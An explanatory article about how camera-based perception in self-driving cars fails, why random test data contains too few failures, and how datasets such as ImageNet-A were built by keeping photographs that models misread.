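# Datasets that expose the failures of vision models in autonomous driving

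## How a car's vision models work and how they can fail

A self-driving car can steer, brake and accelerate with little or no human input. Most designs rely heavily on cameras, and learned software turns the camera images into a description of the road, including where the lanes run, what is in them and what colour the signal is. This software scores well on ordinary test photographs but still fails on some scenes that a human driver would find easy. Researchers have therefore built stress-test datasets by choosing or making scenes that they expected models to fail on. What such a dataset can reveal depends on how the software processes an image and what happens in the car when the output is wrong.

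### From camera frame to steering wheel

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a city junction. The traffic light ahead is green, a van is stopped at the right-hand kerb, and a woman beside it is waiting to cross. Each of the car's cameras produces an image, which the software receives as a grid of pixels with three colour values each.

In a modular system, separately built programs process each camera frame one after another. Detection draws a box around each object and gives it a class and a confidence score, such as "person, 0.93". Segmentation assigns every pixel to a class such as road, pavement, person or vehicle, which shows where the free space is. Tracking matches the boxes to those from earlier frames, so that a pedestrian keeps one identity and the system can estimate their speed and direction. These three tasks make up the perception model. Prediction then estimates where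 each object will be over the next few seconds, planning computes a path and a speed that avoid those places, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking.

In this design, the planner works only from the list of objects that perception produces, not from the image, so if the woman is missing from that list, no later stage can add her. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of driving models, lists this among the main weaknesses of modular systems: early errors pass to later stages and grow.

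An end-to-end driving model replaces the hand-built chain with one network that takes in sensor data and outputs a planned path. The path is often a list of waypoints (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, each the position the car should reach at a set future time. Some networks output the steering angle, throttle and brake directly. Developers train them by imitation, adjusting the network until its paths match those of human drivers, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good driving and penalises bad. Developers do not have to specify in advance which features of a scene matter, but bad paths are harder to diagnose. If the waypoints run through the spot where the woman is standing, an engineer cannot simply look up whether the network failed to detect her or detected her and planned badly. Hu and colleagues also describe these models as fragile in situations that are rare in the training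 data.

Most designs in use in 2026 fall between the two. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, describes three learned parts. A fast encoder combines the data from all sensors into a set of objects. A slower vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle on a road where the lanes are clear. A decoder uses both outputs to produce the trajectory. Waymo trains the three parts together, passing error signals back through all of them, and a separate onboard layer then checks every trajectory. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo calls this check "non-negotiable", arguing that it is hard to understand how a pure end-to-end network reached a decision.

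Tesla relies on an end-to-end network fed by cameras, and the British company Wayve trains a single large model for the whole task. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the companies exaggerate their differences. In it, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained and doesn't specify its architecture, and Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system" about which little is public. According to a sponsored conference report, Nikkei Business' *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), Nvidia, which supplies car makers, runs a classical stack and a reasoning model side by side. Each produces a trajectory, and an arbitration layer picks one.

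For testing, whether a car's vision system outputs an explicit list of objects matters more than what the system is called. An engineer can compare such a list with the scene and count the objects it missed, but if the system outputs only a path, the engineer can score only the path.

### What lidar and radar add

A camera needs light and contrast, and a single image contains no direct measurement of distance. Lidar sends out laser pulses and measures their return to find an object's distance and three-dimensional shape, by day or night. Radar does something similar with radio waves, but it also measures speed and keeps working in fog, glare and dust. Neither can read a sign or tell a red signal from a green one, so cameras remain necessary. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with overlapping views of up to 500 metres (Waymo, 2024). Its cameras have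 built-in cleaning. When a camera's view is limited, Waymo relies on lidar and radar as the backup (Waymo, 2026). Tesla removed radar from its cars in 2021 and has never shipped one with lidar (Digital Trends, *Elon Musk says Tesla Robotaxi still struggles to see pets at night*).

Waymo's 200 million driverless miles are evidence that cameras, radar and lidar work in combination, but they provide very little evidence about cars without lidar. Waymo nevertheless holds that those miles have settled the dispute, and that cameras alone are not enough for safe driverless service at scale. Tesla's operating hours are better evidence for that claim. In October 2026 its robotaxis in Austin stopped running at 11 p.m., and Potter's *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* quotes Musk's explanation that the company is trying to avoid "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark".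 Digital Trends notes that Waymo's cars run around the clock. But Musk's explanation is one company's admission about one kind of object, not a comparison of crash rates.

### Who is driving, and where

Those closing hours are part of Tesla's operational design domain, the conditions in which a company intends its driving system to operate, including places, roads, speeds, weather and time of day. A company can also narrow its domain, as Waymo did in November 2026 when it suspended freeway rides throughout the United States. Waymo did so after California barred its cars from the state's freeways, according to Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty*.

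SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the usual scale for who does the driving, from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, a car that drives itself everywhere, which no company offers. Levels 2 and 4 matter most here. Level 2 is driver assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed while a human watches the road and takes over when necessary. At Level 3, the system drives, but a human must take over on request. Level 4 is driverless operation, in which the system drives within the conditions it was designed for and no human has to be ready to step in. A feature that only warns the driver falls outside the scale because it performs no part of the driving.

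The automation level describes the feature in use. Tesla sells its Full Self-Driving software to private owners as a Level 2 system and also runs taxis without drivers. The same perception error has different consequences in the two settings. If the model misses a pedestrian at the kerb, an attentive driver at Level 2 may still brake, but at Level 4 another sensor or software component has to correct the error.

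### One junction, four difficulties

Fog makes the junction harder for the model, which must now recognize known objects in unfamiliar conditions. It has trained on people, vans and signals, but in fog they look unlike the training images.

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it differs from the model's training data. It can differ in appearance, as when fog covers a street, or in content, as when a sofa lies in the lane. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Uhlemeyer et al., 2023) explains that driving networks usually work with a closed set of classes and are unreliable on anything outside it. A standard classifier divides 100% of its confidence among the classes on its list, so it labels the sofa as a car, road, or whichever other class fits best.

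A natural adversarial example is an unaltered real image that is clear to a human and that someone has selected because a model gets it wrong. At Hot Chips, a conference on processors, a Waymo engineer showed a picture in which an apparent red balloon in front of a traffic signal was misread as a red light. ASCII.jp's *Teslaの「カメラ単体」を否定する理由 Waymoが明かした自動運転の壁と自社製プロセッサー* (2026) adds that even Gemini still seems unable to tell whether it is a balloon or a light.

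In the last version, the weather is fine and the road is clear, but the back of the van has a sticker printed with a pattern computed to make the detector miss the van. This is an adversarial attack, an input that someone has altered or built to make a model make a mistake.

These categories overlap. The fog and sofa examples describe how a scene differs from the training data, while "natural adversarial example" describes how a picture was selected for a collection, so a foggy photograph qualifies if a model fails on it. An attack differs from the others because someone causes the failure deliberately. This matters in practice because training on more foggy images may well help with fog but do little against a person who can design a new pattern.

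### Corner cases and the long tail

A corner case is a rare or unusual driving situation that a system may handle wrongly. Engineers have usually sorted corner cases by example. An overexposed image is a pixel-level case, fog or a foreign city is a domain-level case, and an unfamiliar animal is an object-level case. Scene-level cases contain known objects in unusual numbers or places, and scenario-level cases involve a dangerous course of events, such as a pedestrian jumping out from behind a parked car.

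*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) objects that such lists reflect what humans find strange and ignore what the model has trained on. One earlier taxonomy counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler worked only in traffic jams. The paper instead defines an image x with label y as a corner case if P(x, y) ≈ 0, where P is the distribution of the training set. The sofa qualifies because its label has a probability near zero, even though the image as a whole is ordinary. In the fog example, the label is common, P(y) > 0, but the image is improbable, P(x) ≈ 0. Fog therefore stops being a corner case once the developers add enough foggy images to the training set.

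The definition is harder to apply than it looks. An image has millions of pixel values, and almost any new photograph is improbable if all of them count, so in practice the result depends on a learned score that stands in for P. The definition also does not cover dangers that may be common in the training data, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car. Schmidt and colleagues treat such cases as partly a matter of driving behaviour, such as "drive slowly near parked cars", and leave them to later work.

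The long tail is the set of driving situations that are each rare but together make up a real share of driving risk. Waymo says its cars regularly encounter one-in-a-million events, because the fleet drives millions of miles a week.

### How perception errs

Six kinds of error cover most of what can go wrong between the camera and the planner.

| Error | At the junction | How it can lead to a crash |
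|---|---|---|
| Missed object | No box appears around the woman | The planner treats her place as free space |
| False object | A shadow comes out as a pedestrian | The car brakes hard and the driver behind runs into it |
| Wrong class | The woman comes out as a post | The prediction keeps her at the kerb when she steps out |
| Wrong position | The van comes out a metre too far to the right | The planned path clips it |
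| Lost track | The woman passes behind the van and reappears as a new object | Her speed and direction have to build up again; in half a second the car covers seven metres |
| No warning of an impaired sensor | Mud covers half the lens and the output shows an empty road | The car keeps its speed, and a supervising driver gets no prompt |

Any of these errors can contribute to a crash, but most instances are harmless. Cameras deliver many frames a second, so a box that vanishes for one frame usually returns in the next. An error becomes dangerous when it concerns something in or near the car's path, lasts long enough to affect the plan, and isn't corrected by another sensor or a human. Getting the class wrong may matter little, because the planner still brakes for a sofa classified as a parked car. Missing an object or failing to report mud is worse, because the planner then receives no information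 that would make it drive more cautiously.

### How researchers score the models

Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes people have drawn. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. If each box covers 100 pixels and they share 60, the IoU is 60/140, or 0.43. That is below the common threshold of 0.5, so the object counts as missed.

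Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. If the test images contain 100 pedestrians and the detector draws 90 boxes, 80 of them correct, precision is 80/90, or 89%, and recall is 80/100, or 80%.

Precision and recall both depend on how confident the detector must be before a box counts. Lowering this confidence threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off in one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose there are two pedestrians and the detector's three boxes, from most to least confident, are right, wrong and right. Precision is 1 when it finds the first pedestrian and 2/3 when it finds the second, so average precision is their mean, 0.83. In their basic form, these measures do not account for danger, so missing a pedestrian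 ten metres ahead counts the same as missing one on a pavement two hundred metres away.

Methods for detecting unfamiliar input need other measures. They score how strange each image or pixel is and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random pixel from an unfamiliar object, such as a sofa, scores higher than a random pixel from ordinary street. An AUROC of 0.9 means that the method ranks nine in ten such pairs correctly, while random guessing gives 0.5.

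AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting the sofa's pixels. A high score is much harder to get when those pixels are few. If the sofa fills 1% of the image, random guessing scores about 0.01.

The false-positive rate at 95% recall is the share of ordinary pixels that the method flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of the sofa's pixels. At a rate of 10%, the method wrongly flags about 200,000 pixels in an image of two million. If the sofa covers 20,000 pixels, fewer than one in ten flagged pixels belong to it, yet the AUROC may still be above 0.95.

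## Why randomly collected driving data contains too few failures

All the scores described so far depend on which images are in the test set. Randomly sampling scenes from recorded drives is a poor way to build one for driving, because each situation then appears about as often as it does on the road. Serious failures are so rare that a sample of any practical size will contain few or none, and a test without failures is weaker evidence of safety than one might expect.

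### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p in any one trial, where a trial can be a mile or a scene, and suppose the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find out how bad the system could be and still have a 5% chance of a clean run, set this expression equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

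p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small.

If n independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. After a thousand scenes without a failure, the rate could still be as high as three per thousand. Consecutive frames from a camera running at ten frames a second are not independent, so 10,000 of them, which cover 17 minutes of one drive, count as far fewer than 10,000 trials.

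Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked the same question about whole vehicles in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, and concluded that they would need millions, if not billions, of test miles. They used the 2013 US death rate for human driving as a benchmark, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

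This test is also hard to pass. Human drivers would average three deaths over 275 million miles, so a fleet exactly as safe as they are has only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. A fleet twice as safe has a 22% chance. Since even a good fleet will probably have a death, we need to know how many miles it takes to measure a rate above zero. For a count of x deaths, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96/√x of the rate. Reducing the margin to 20% takes (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

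Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers is no easier. If the fleet's true death rate is 20% lower than theirs, a test of 5 billion miles has a 50% chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same 100 cars.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's estimate, like similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, uses the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. It proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection matters little for the 5-billion-mile figure, which corresponds to about 43 deaths. Kalra and Paddock use the Gaussian approximation only where they expect more than 30 failures. But an exact calculation is necessary for a fleet with one or two deaths.

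### How far driverless fleets have come

In 2016, these distances looked out of reach. Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Ten years later, Waymo's fleet has reached the smallest of RAND's figures. The company reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and in October the chief executive of its parent company put the total above 300 million, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026).

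Those miles did include a death. In September 2025 a motorcyclist died after running into the back of a Waymo car and falling into the road, where another car hit the rider and drove off, according to federal crash records cited in an Arizona news report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Nothing in the report suggests that Waymo's software made a mistake, but the human rate of 1.09 includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to count this one. With one death, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, the expected number of deaths at which the chance of seeing at most one is 5%. The required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and a second death would raise it to about 580 million.

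The comparison is also less precise than the formula suggests. RAND's benchmark covers all motor vehicles, including motorcycles, on all roads in the country, including freeways. Waymo compares itself with human drivers on surface streets in the cities it serves, and according to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the data come only from urban roads the company had already mapped. The formula also assumes a single failure rate, but Waymo has changed its hardware and software over time, so an earlier version of the car drove the first million miles.

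Waymo does not publish a separate death rate. It groups deaths with serious injuries, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* notes that the company still has too few miles to separate them. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so fewer miles are needed to measure changes in their rate. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 161 million miles would be enough to show a 20% improvement in the injury rate. Waymo has passed that, so its injury statistics can support conclusions about the streets where it drives. Clubic reports that Waymo drove 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, the 11-billion-mile test for deaths would take 55 years, although the fleet is growing.

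No other company's total changes this. Tesla announced in December 2026 that its robotaxis had covered 10 million miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that number includes supervised driving. Even if all of it was driverless and nobody died, the 3/n upper bound would be 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times RAND's human benchmark. The bound is this high because 10 million miles is too few to distinguish a very safe fleet from a very dangerous one, so it is not evidence that the cars are that dangerous.

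### Most of the risk can sit in very little of the driving

Developers do not have to wait for people to die. They can count the errors of the perception model, which are far more common than fatal crashes. But errors are not spread evenly over the driving. One way to see the effect is to divide driving into situations and add up the risk from each:

R = f₁q₁ + f₂q₂ + f₃q₃ + … = Σ fᵢqᵢ

Here fᵢ is situation i's share of driving, qᵢ is the probability that the system fails in that situation, and R is the probability that it fails in a randomly chosen scene.

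In an invented example, rare situations make up 0.03% of driving. The system fails in one in a hundred of these situations and one in a million of all others.

| | Share of driving (f) | Failure rate (q) | Contribution to risk (f × q) | Failures expected in 10,000 random scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare situations | 0.03% | 1 in 100 | 3.0 in a million | 0.03 |
| All other driving | 99.97% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0 in a million | 0.01 |
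| Total | 100% | | 4.0 in a million | 0.04 |

Rare situations make up a tiny fraction of driving but account for three quarters of the risk. A random test of 10,000 scenes would contain about three of them and would have a 96% chance of showing no failures at all. The developer could then claim a failure rate below 3 in 10,000, which is 75 times the true rate. The test also wouldn't help engineers improve the system. If they halved the failure rate in rare situations, the total risk would fall by more than a third, but the expected number of failures in the test would only drop from 0.04 to 0.025. The test would almost certainly show no failures either before or after the change.

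If all 10,000 test scenes instead come from the rare situations, the system fails in about 100 of them, which puts its failure rate in those situations between roughly 0.8% and 1.2%. Halving that rate would be visible as a drop to about 50 failures. The engineers also have 100 failures to examine. This is the statistical case for stress-test datasets. Collecting the same 10,000 rare scenes by random sampling would mean recording and labelling about 33 million scenes.

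### How Waymo found its rare miles

The 0.03% in the example is a real figure from *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which presents 4,021 short driving segments that Waymo released in 2025 for testing end-to-end driving models. The paper describes the search for unusual scenes in Waymo's logs, which mix autonomous and manual driving, and reports the yield from one recent batch.

The batch contained 6,391,012 miles. An automatic filter that combined hand-written rules with a multimodal language model kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. The rules sorted the driving into categories such as construction zones, vehicles cutting in, special vehicles, and debris on the road (including animals and furniture). People then reviewed what the filter had kept and discarded about 70% of it as ordinary, which left about 0.03% of the original distance, or roughly one mile in 3,000.

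So even a company with millions of logged miles had to discard nearly all of them to get a test set of difficult scenes. But 0.03% is the share of driving that met Waymo's criteria for "long-tail", not the share in which a model fails. A model may handle many of these scenes well, and it may fail in scenes that the filter passed over. The filter's rules rely on labels that Waymo's software generated automatically, including detected and tracked objects, so a rule that looks for an object cannot find one that the software missed completely. The filter is therefore likely to be weakest at finding the failures that a perception researcher would most want to see.

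Xu and colleagues also compared their collection with other driving datasets by having Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the rarity of each scene from 0 to 100. Their collection scored well above the others, and its rarest tenth averaged about 93. This is weaker evidence than the mileage count, because the ratings reflect how rare a scene looks to a language model rather than how often it happens. Gemini also belongs to Waymo's parent company.

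### How many kinds of event are still missing

A filter can only search for categories that someone has thought of. Schmidt and colleagues argue that listing scenarios one by one does not scale, because the variety on the road is endless. Researchers can still estimate how much of that variety a fleet has not yet encountered.

The method is the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose a fleet has logged N unusual events and sorted them into kinds, and that N₁ of these kinds have occurred exactly once. The probability that the next unusual event will be of a kind nobody has logged is then approximately

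N₁/N.

The chance that the next unusual event a fleet logs will be of a new kind is about N₁/N, where N is the number of unusual events logged so far and N₁ is the number of kinds that appear only once. This is because an event picked at random from the log would be new to someone who had seen all the others only if it were the sole example of its kind, which is true of N₁ of the N events. If a fleet has logged 1,000 unusual events and 200 kinds appear just once, the next event has about a one in five chance of being of a new kind.

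The estimate depends on how finely people sort the events, since a sofa and an armchair on the road can count as one kind or two. It holds only for more driving under similar conditions, so a log from Phoenix is little help in predicting what will turn up in a snowy city. It also predicts only how often new kinds of event will appear, but not what they will be or whether the car will cope with them.

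A company can improve its cars by driving until something surprising happens, fixing the problem and driving on. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that this may stop working long before the cars are safe enough, depending on how the surprises are distributed. For example, two cars might each meet one dangerous surprise every 10,000 miles, but the first has ten kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100,000 miles, while the second has 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in a billion miles.

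After a million miles, the first car's developers have almost certainly seen all ten kinds of surprise and fixed them. The second car's developers have seen about 100 surprises, practically all different, and fixing them has removed 100 of 100,000 problems, which makes the car 0.1% safer. Koopman calls the second distribution heavy-tailed because extremely rare kinds make up so much of the total. The Good-Turing estimate can help tell the two cases apart before anyone has spent a decade driving. Hardly any of the kinds recorded in the first car's million-mile log would appear only once, whereas nearly all of those in the second car's log would.

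However, the software partly determines how heavy the tail is. If each fix covers only the object that caused the failure, a sofa, a mattress and a ladder are three separate surprises. A model that learns to avoid anything solid in its lane handles all three, along with many objects its developers never saw. Koopman's argument is strongest against systems that learn case by case. One way to check whether a model does so is to test it on kinds of objects that were absent from its training.

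### Rare events are also hard to learn from

The rarity of failures makes models harder to train as well as to test. Henry Liu and Shuo Feng call this the "curse of rarity" in *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). At each step of training a neural network, the training program takes a batch of examples, calculates how the network's parameters should change to reduce the error on each one, and applies the average change. If safety-critical events are rare, most examples contribute nothing to what the network learns about them, and the few that do contribute make the average change vary widely from batch to batch.

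In the earlier example, a batch of 1,000 random scenes contains 0.3 scenes from the rare situations on average, so about three batches in four contain none. When one does appear, the whole correction for rare situations depends on that single scene. If events of interest make up a share p of the data, n random examples contain about np of them, and the relative error of anything estimated from them shrinks only as 1/√(np). If the events become 100 times rarer, the developer needs 100 times as much data for the same relative error.

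Koopman's argument depends on there being many kinds of surprise, while the problem Liu and Feng describe would exist even if there were only one kind, provided it was rare enough. This problem also gets worse as cars become safer, because they produce fewer failures per mile to learn from. Similarly, Kalra and Paddock found that the safer vehicles are, the more miles of testing it takes to measure their safety.

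A simulator that generates traffic scenes at random has the same problem as a real fleet, because nearly all the traffic it produces is uneventful. A scene has many variables, including the position and speed of every road user, the weather and the light, and only a small fraction of the possible combinations is dangerous. Someone still has to direct the sampling towards that fraction.

### What an enriched dataset leaves out

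The main objection to stress-test datasets is that their scenes are deliberately selected, so they can measure q in the risk sum, how often the system fails in a situation, but not f, how often the situation arises. A failure rate of 1% on difficult scenes means 3 failures per million scenes on the road if such scenes make up 0.03% of driving, and 30 per million if they make up 0.3%. The dataset alone cannot determine that share, so no one can calculate a crash rate from it.

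A test set can rank two models incorrectly if its mix of scenes differs from the mix on the road. If half of a test set shows debris and the other half shows cars cutting in, a model A that fails on 2% of the debris and 6% of the cut-ins has an average failure rate of 4%. A model B that fails on 5% and 4% averages 4.5%, so it looks worse. But if cut-ins are five times as common on the road as debris, the weighted averages are 5.3% for A and 4.2% for B, so B is better. Selection can also distort the measured failure rates within each type of scene. If the curators kept only scenes that a particular model got wrong, that model's failure rate on the set is 100%, however good it is.

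A situation's frequency, f, and the system's failure rate in it, q, can be estimated from different data. Ordinary fleet logs are enough for f, because counting how often a situation arises does not require the system to fail. In a log the size of Waymo's batch, a situation that occurs once in 100,000 miles will appear about 64 times, which is enough to estimate its frequency to within about 25%. The failure rate comes from the stress test, and multiplying the two gives that situation's contribution to the risk. The test scenes must be a fair sample of their situation, chosen for their content rather than because a model failed on them.

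Many uses of a stress test do not require f. An engineer can compare two versions of a model on the same rainy scenes to see whether last week's change made it worse at detecting pedestrians in the rain. A company that has found a fault can test whether its fix works. These results are useful even though they are not crash rates, and 10,000 random scenes would probably reveal nothing about either the change or the fix.

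The reply still does not give a crash rate, though. Most perception errors are harmless, so each term of the sum must also be multiplied by the probability that an error in that situation leads to a crash, and labelled images contain little information about that probability. In the illustrative example, ordinary driving also still contributes a quarter of the risk, and confirming its failure rate of one in a million takes millions of scenes. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommended supplementing road testing with simulation, scenario tests and other methods, and warned that even with all of them the safety of a driverless car might remain uncertain until after its release. If nobody has yet recorded a kind of event, both f and q are unknown, and nobody may think to test for it until a fleet encounters it on the road.

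## Tests with photographs chosen because models misread them

Researchers can find failures nobody thought to look for by running a model on a large pool of labelled photographs and keeping the ones it gets wrong. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, did this with image classifiers, models that give a whole photograph a single label. Most earlier work on fooling such models used images that researchers had altered, often by making tiny changes to the pixels. Hendrycks and colleagues used unaltered photographs, and accuracy still fell from about 90% to about 2%.

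The classifiers had learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its test photographs tend to be clear close-ups, which a model can often classify correctly by using shortcut cues, features that accompany an object without being part of it. For example, cows usually stand in green pasture, so a model can learn to answer "cow" when it detects grass. This shortcut works on ordinary test photographs but fails when the cow is standing on a road.

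### Filtering 81,413 dragonflies

The method, called adversarial filtration, is to take a pool of examples, remove those that a chosen model gets right, and build a test from the rest. Researchers in natural language processing had already used it to remove the easiest examples from their tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues kept only the hardest.

The researchers first picked 200 ImageNet classes for which a mistake would be egregious, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle, rather than forgivable, such as confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier. They then downloaded photographs from the wildlife site iNaturalist, the photo site Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo, and used the labels and tags added by users as provisional correct answers.

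The researchers ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on ten crops of each photograph. They discarded the photograph if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, so that no near misses remained. Some confusions, such as Persian cat with lynx, were still far too common, so they kept at most 15 photographs of each. Finally, graduate students who had memorised the classes went through the shortlist and picked clear photographs that showed only one class.

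| Stage | Dragonfly photographs left |
|---|---|
| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 |
| Remove those that a ResNet-50 recognised | 8,925 |
| Limit repeated confusions | 1,452 |
| Select by hand | 80 |

The last number reflects how much time the students had, and hundreds more dragonfly photographs would have qualified. The 8,925 figure is more informative because it means both models misclassified about 11% of ordinary users' dragonfly photographs on all ten crops. Across all 200 classes, the process produced the 7,500 images in ImageNet-A.

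A companion set, ImageNet-O, contains 2,000 images of things outside the 1,000 classes the models were trained on. A good model should label these with low confidence, so the researchers kept images that a ResNet-50 assigned to one of its classes with high confidence. For example, the training classes included triceratops but not Tyrannosaurus rex, which looks similar enough to mislead the models. The same problem arises in driving when an unknown object lies on the road.

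### Why other models failed too

DenseNet-121, a classifier not used in the filtering, got 2.16% of ImageNet-A right, while random guessing among the 200 classes would get 0.5%. Such models usually score 90% or more on ordinary photographs of the same classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students would get about 90% of ImageNet-A right. On ImageNet-O, DenseNet-121's confidence was no better than random scores at identifying unfamiliar images. Its AUPR was 16.1%, and random scores would give 16.7% because one in six images in that test was unfamiliar.

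DenseNet-121's result on ImageNet-A matters more than ResNet-50's, because the researchers chose images that ResNet-50 misread. If two models each misread 10% of a pool of photographs and their mistakes were unrelated, the second model should correctly classify 90% of the images that fooled the first. DenseNet-121 correctly classified only 2%, so the two models must share weaknesses. Altered images often fool a narrower range of models. Hendrycks and colleagues cite evidence that most images altered to fool one model work only on models of the same family.

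Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, cite a finding that separately trained models make the same errors more often than their accuracy alone would predict. They also cite a comparison in which convolutional networks, the type that includes ResNet-50, made errors similar to one another's, but their errors overlapped with those of humans barely more than expected by chance. However, another study they cite found that models make more varied errors when trained on different data or with different methods.

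Shared weaknesses matter when a car relies on a second vision model to catch the first one's mistakes. If each model misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the misses are unrelated, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million. If the second model shares half of the first one's misses, both fail once in 2,000, which is 500 times as often. Lidar may be a better backup than another camera model because it measures something different.

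### What the models got wrong

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate images and described several patterns in the models' mistakes. Some mistakes came from the background, because the models associated wood with nails, snow with shovels, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Others came from colour or texture. A model confidently labelled one picture "banana" but classified it correctly once the researchers changed the colours. The models also overgeneralised, for instance by treating thin radiating lines as a harvestman, a long-legged relative of the spider. The model that took a red balloon for a traffic light seems to have made the same kind of mistake.

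In another example, the predicted class of a swimming alligator changed between frames, with labels including cliff, lynx and fox squirrel. Such unstable labels would make it hard for a car to predict what an object will do next, although this is only one anecdote.

These descriptions suggest causes but do not measure how much each one contributes. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) measured the background's effect. Ten volunteers cropped the ImageNet-A pictures tightly around the target object, and ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0% to 25%. Cropping also enlarges the object in the model's input, so they repeated the test with the object's size held roughly constant, and accuracy reached 17%. Removing the background therefore accounted for about two thirds of the gain, and enlarging the object for the rest.

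In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0.09% to 14.58% by enlarging each picture and keeping only its centre. They warn that a model could score higher on ImageNet-A just by learning to zoom in on the middle, without getting any better at recognising unusual objects.

They also tested CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pictures and captions from the internet. It scored 71% on the uncropped images and 97% when they counted an image as correct if any of 36 crops worked. Random guessing would score 18% on the 36-crop measure, and a real system would not know which crop to use. Still, the result suggests that CLIP could recognise nearly all the objects if given the right crop. ResNet-50 still failed on three quarters of the images after they had been cropped by hand, so poor framing explains only part of its errors.

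The filter had also selected some bad test images, and Li and colleagues removed 127, including one labeled "ambulance" that contained no ambulance. They then built a harder set from the crops that ResNet-50 still misread. Two trained people got 77% and 80% of a 600-image sample right, while the best model tested got 50% of the whole set right. Both people failed on the same 47 images, so some images that a model misreads are also hard for humans.

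### How the benchmark aged

Larger models soon scored much higher. Orhan's *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (December 2019) reported results for models that Facebook had trained on about a billion Instagram images. One network scored 10.2% on ImageNet-A when trained on ImageNet alone and 45.4% when also trained on the Instagram images. The largest network scored 61.0%. According to Li and colleagues, the highest score had reached 83.7% by 2020.

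Training directly on the failures worked much less well. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A and tested it on the remaining 20%, and it still scored below 2%. Learning from failures may still be useful, because ImageNet-A is small and the cap on repeated confusions made it deliberately varied, so the test images may have had little in common with the training images. But a developer who adds a few thousand varied failures to the training data cannot assume that the model will handle new ones.

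The higher scores may not mean that the underlying weaknesses are gone. Orhan also tested the Facebook models on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The largest model went by shape in 43% of its decisions, compared with 26% for a network trained only on ImageNet and 96% for humans. A model can therefore get six times as many ImageNet-A pictures right and still rely heavily on texture. Li and colleagues raise another doubt, that training images from the internet may come from the same sources as the test images.

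There is also evidence of progress. Peychev and colleagues sorted the errors of 962 models on the ordinary ImageNet test and found that severe errors made up a smaller share of the more accurate models' errors. Among equally accurate models, those trained on more data also made fewer severe errors.

When newer models do well on a test, researchers can replace it by filtering pictures again with one of those models. CLIP classified most of ImageNet-A correctly. Taesiri and colleagues later built ImageNet-Hard from pictures that CLIP misclassified at all 324 combinations of zoom and position they tried. Classifiers that work at the usual image resolution scored below 19% on it.

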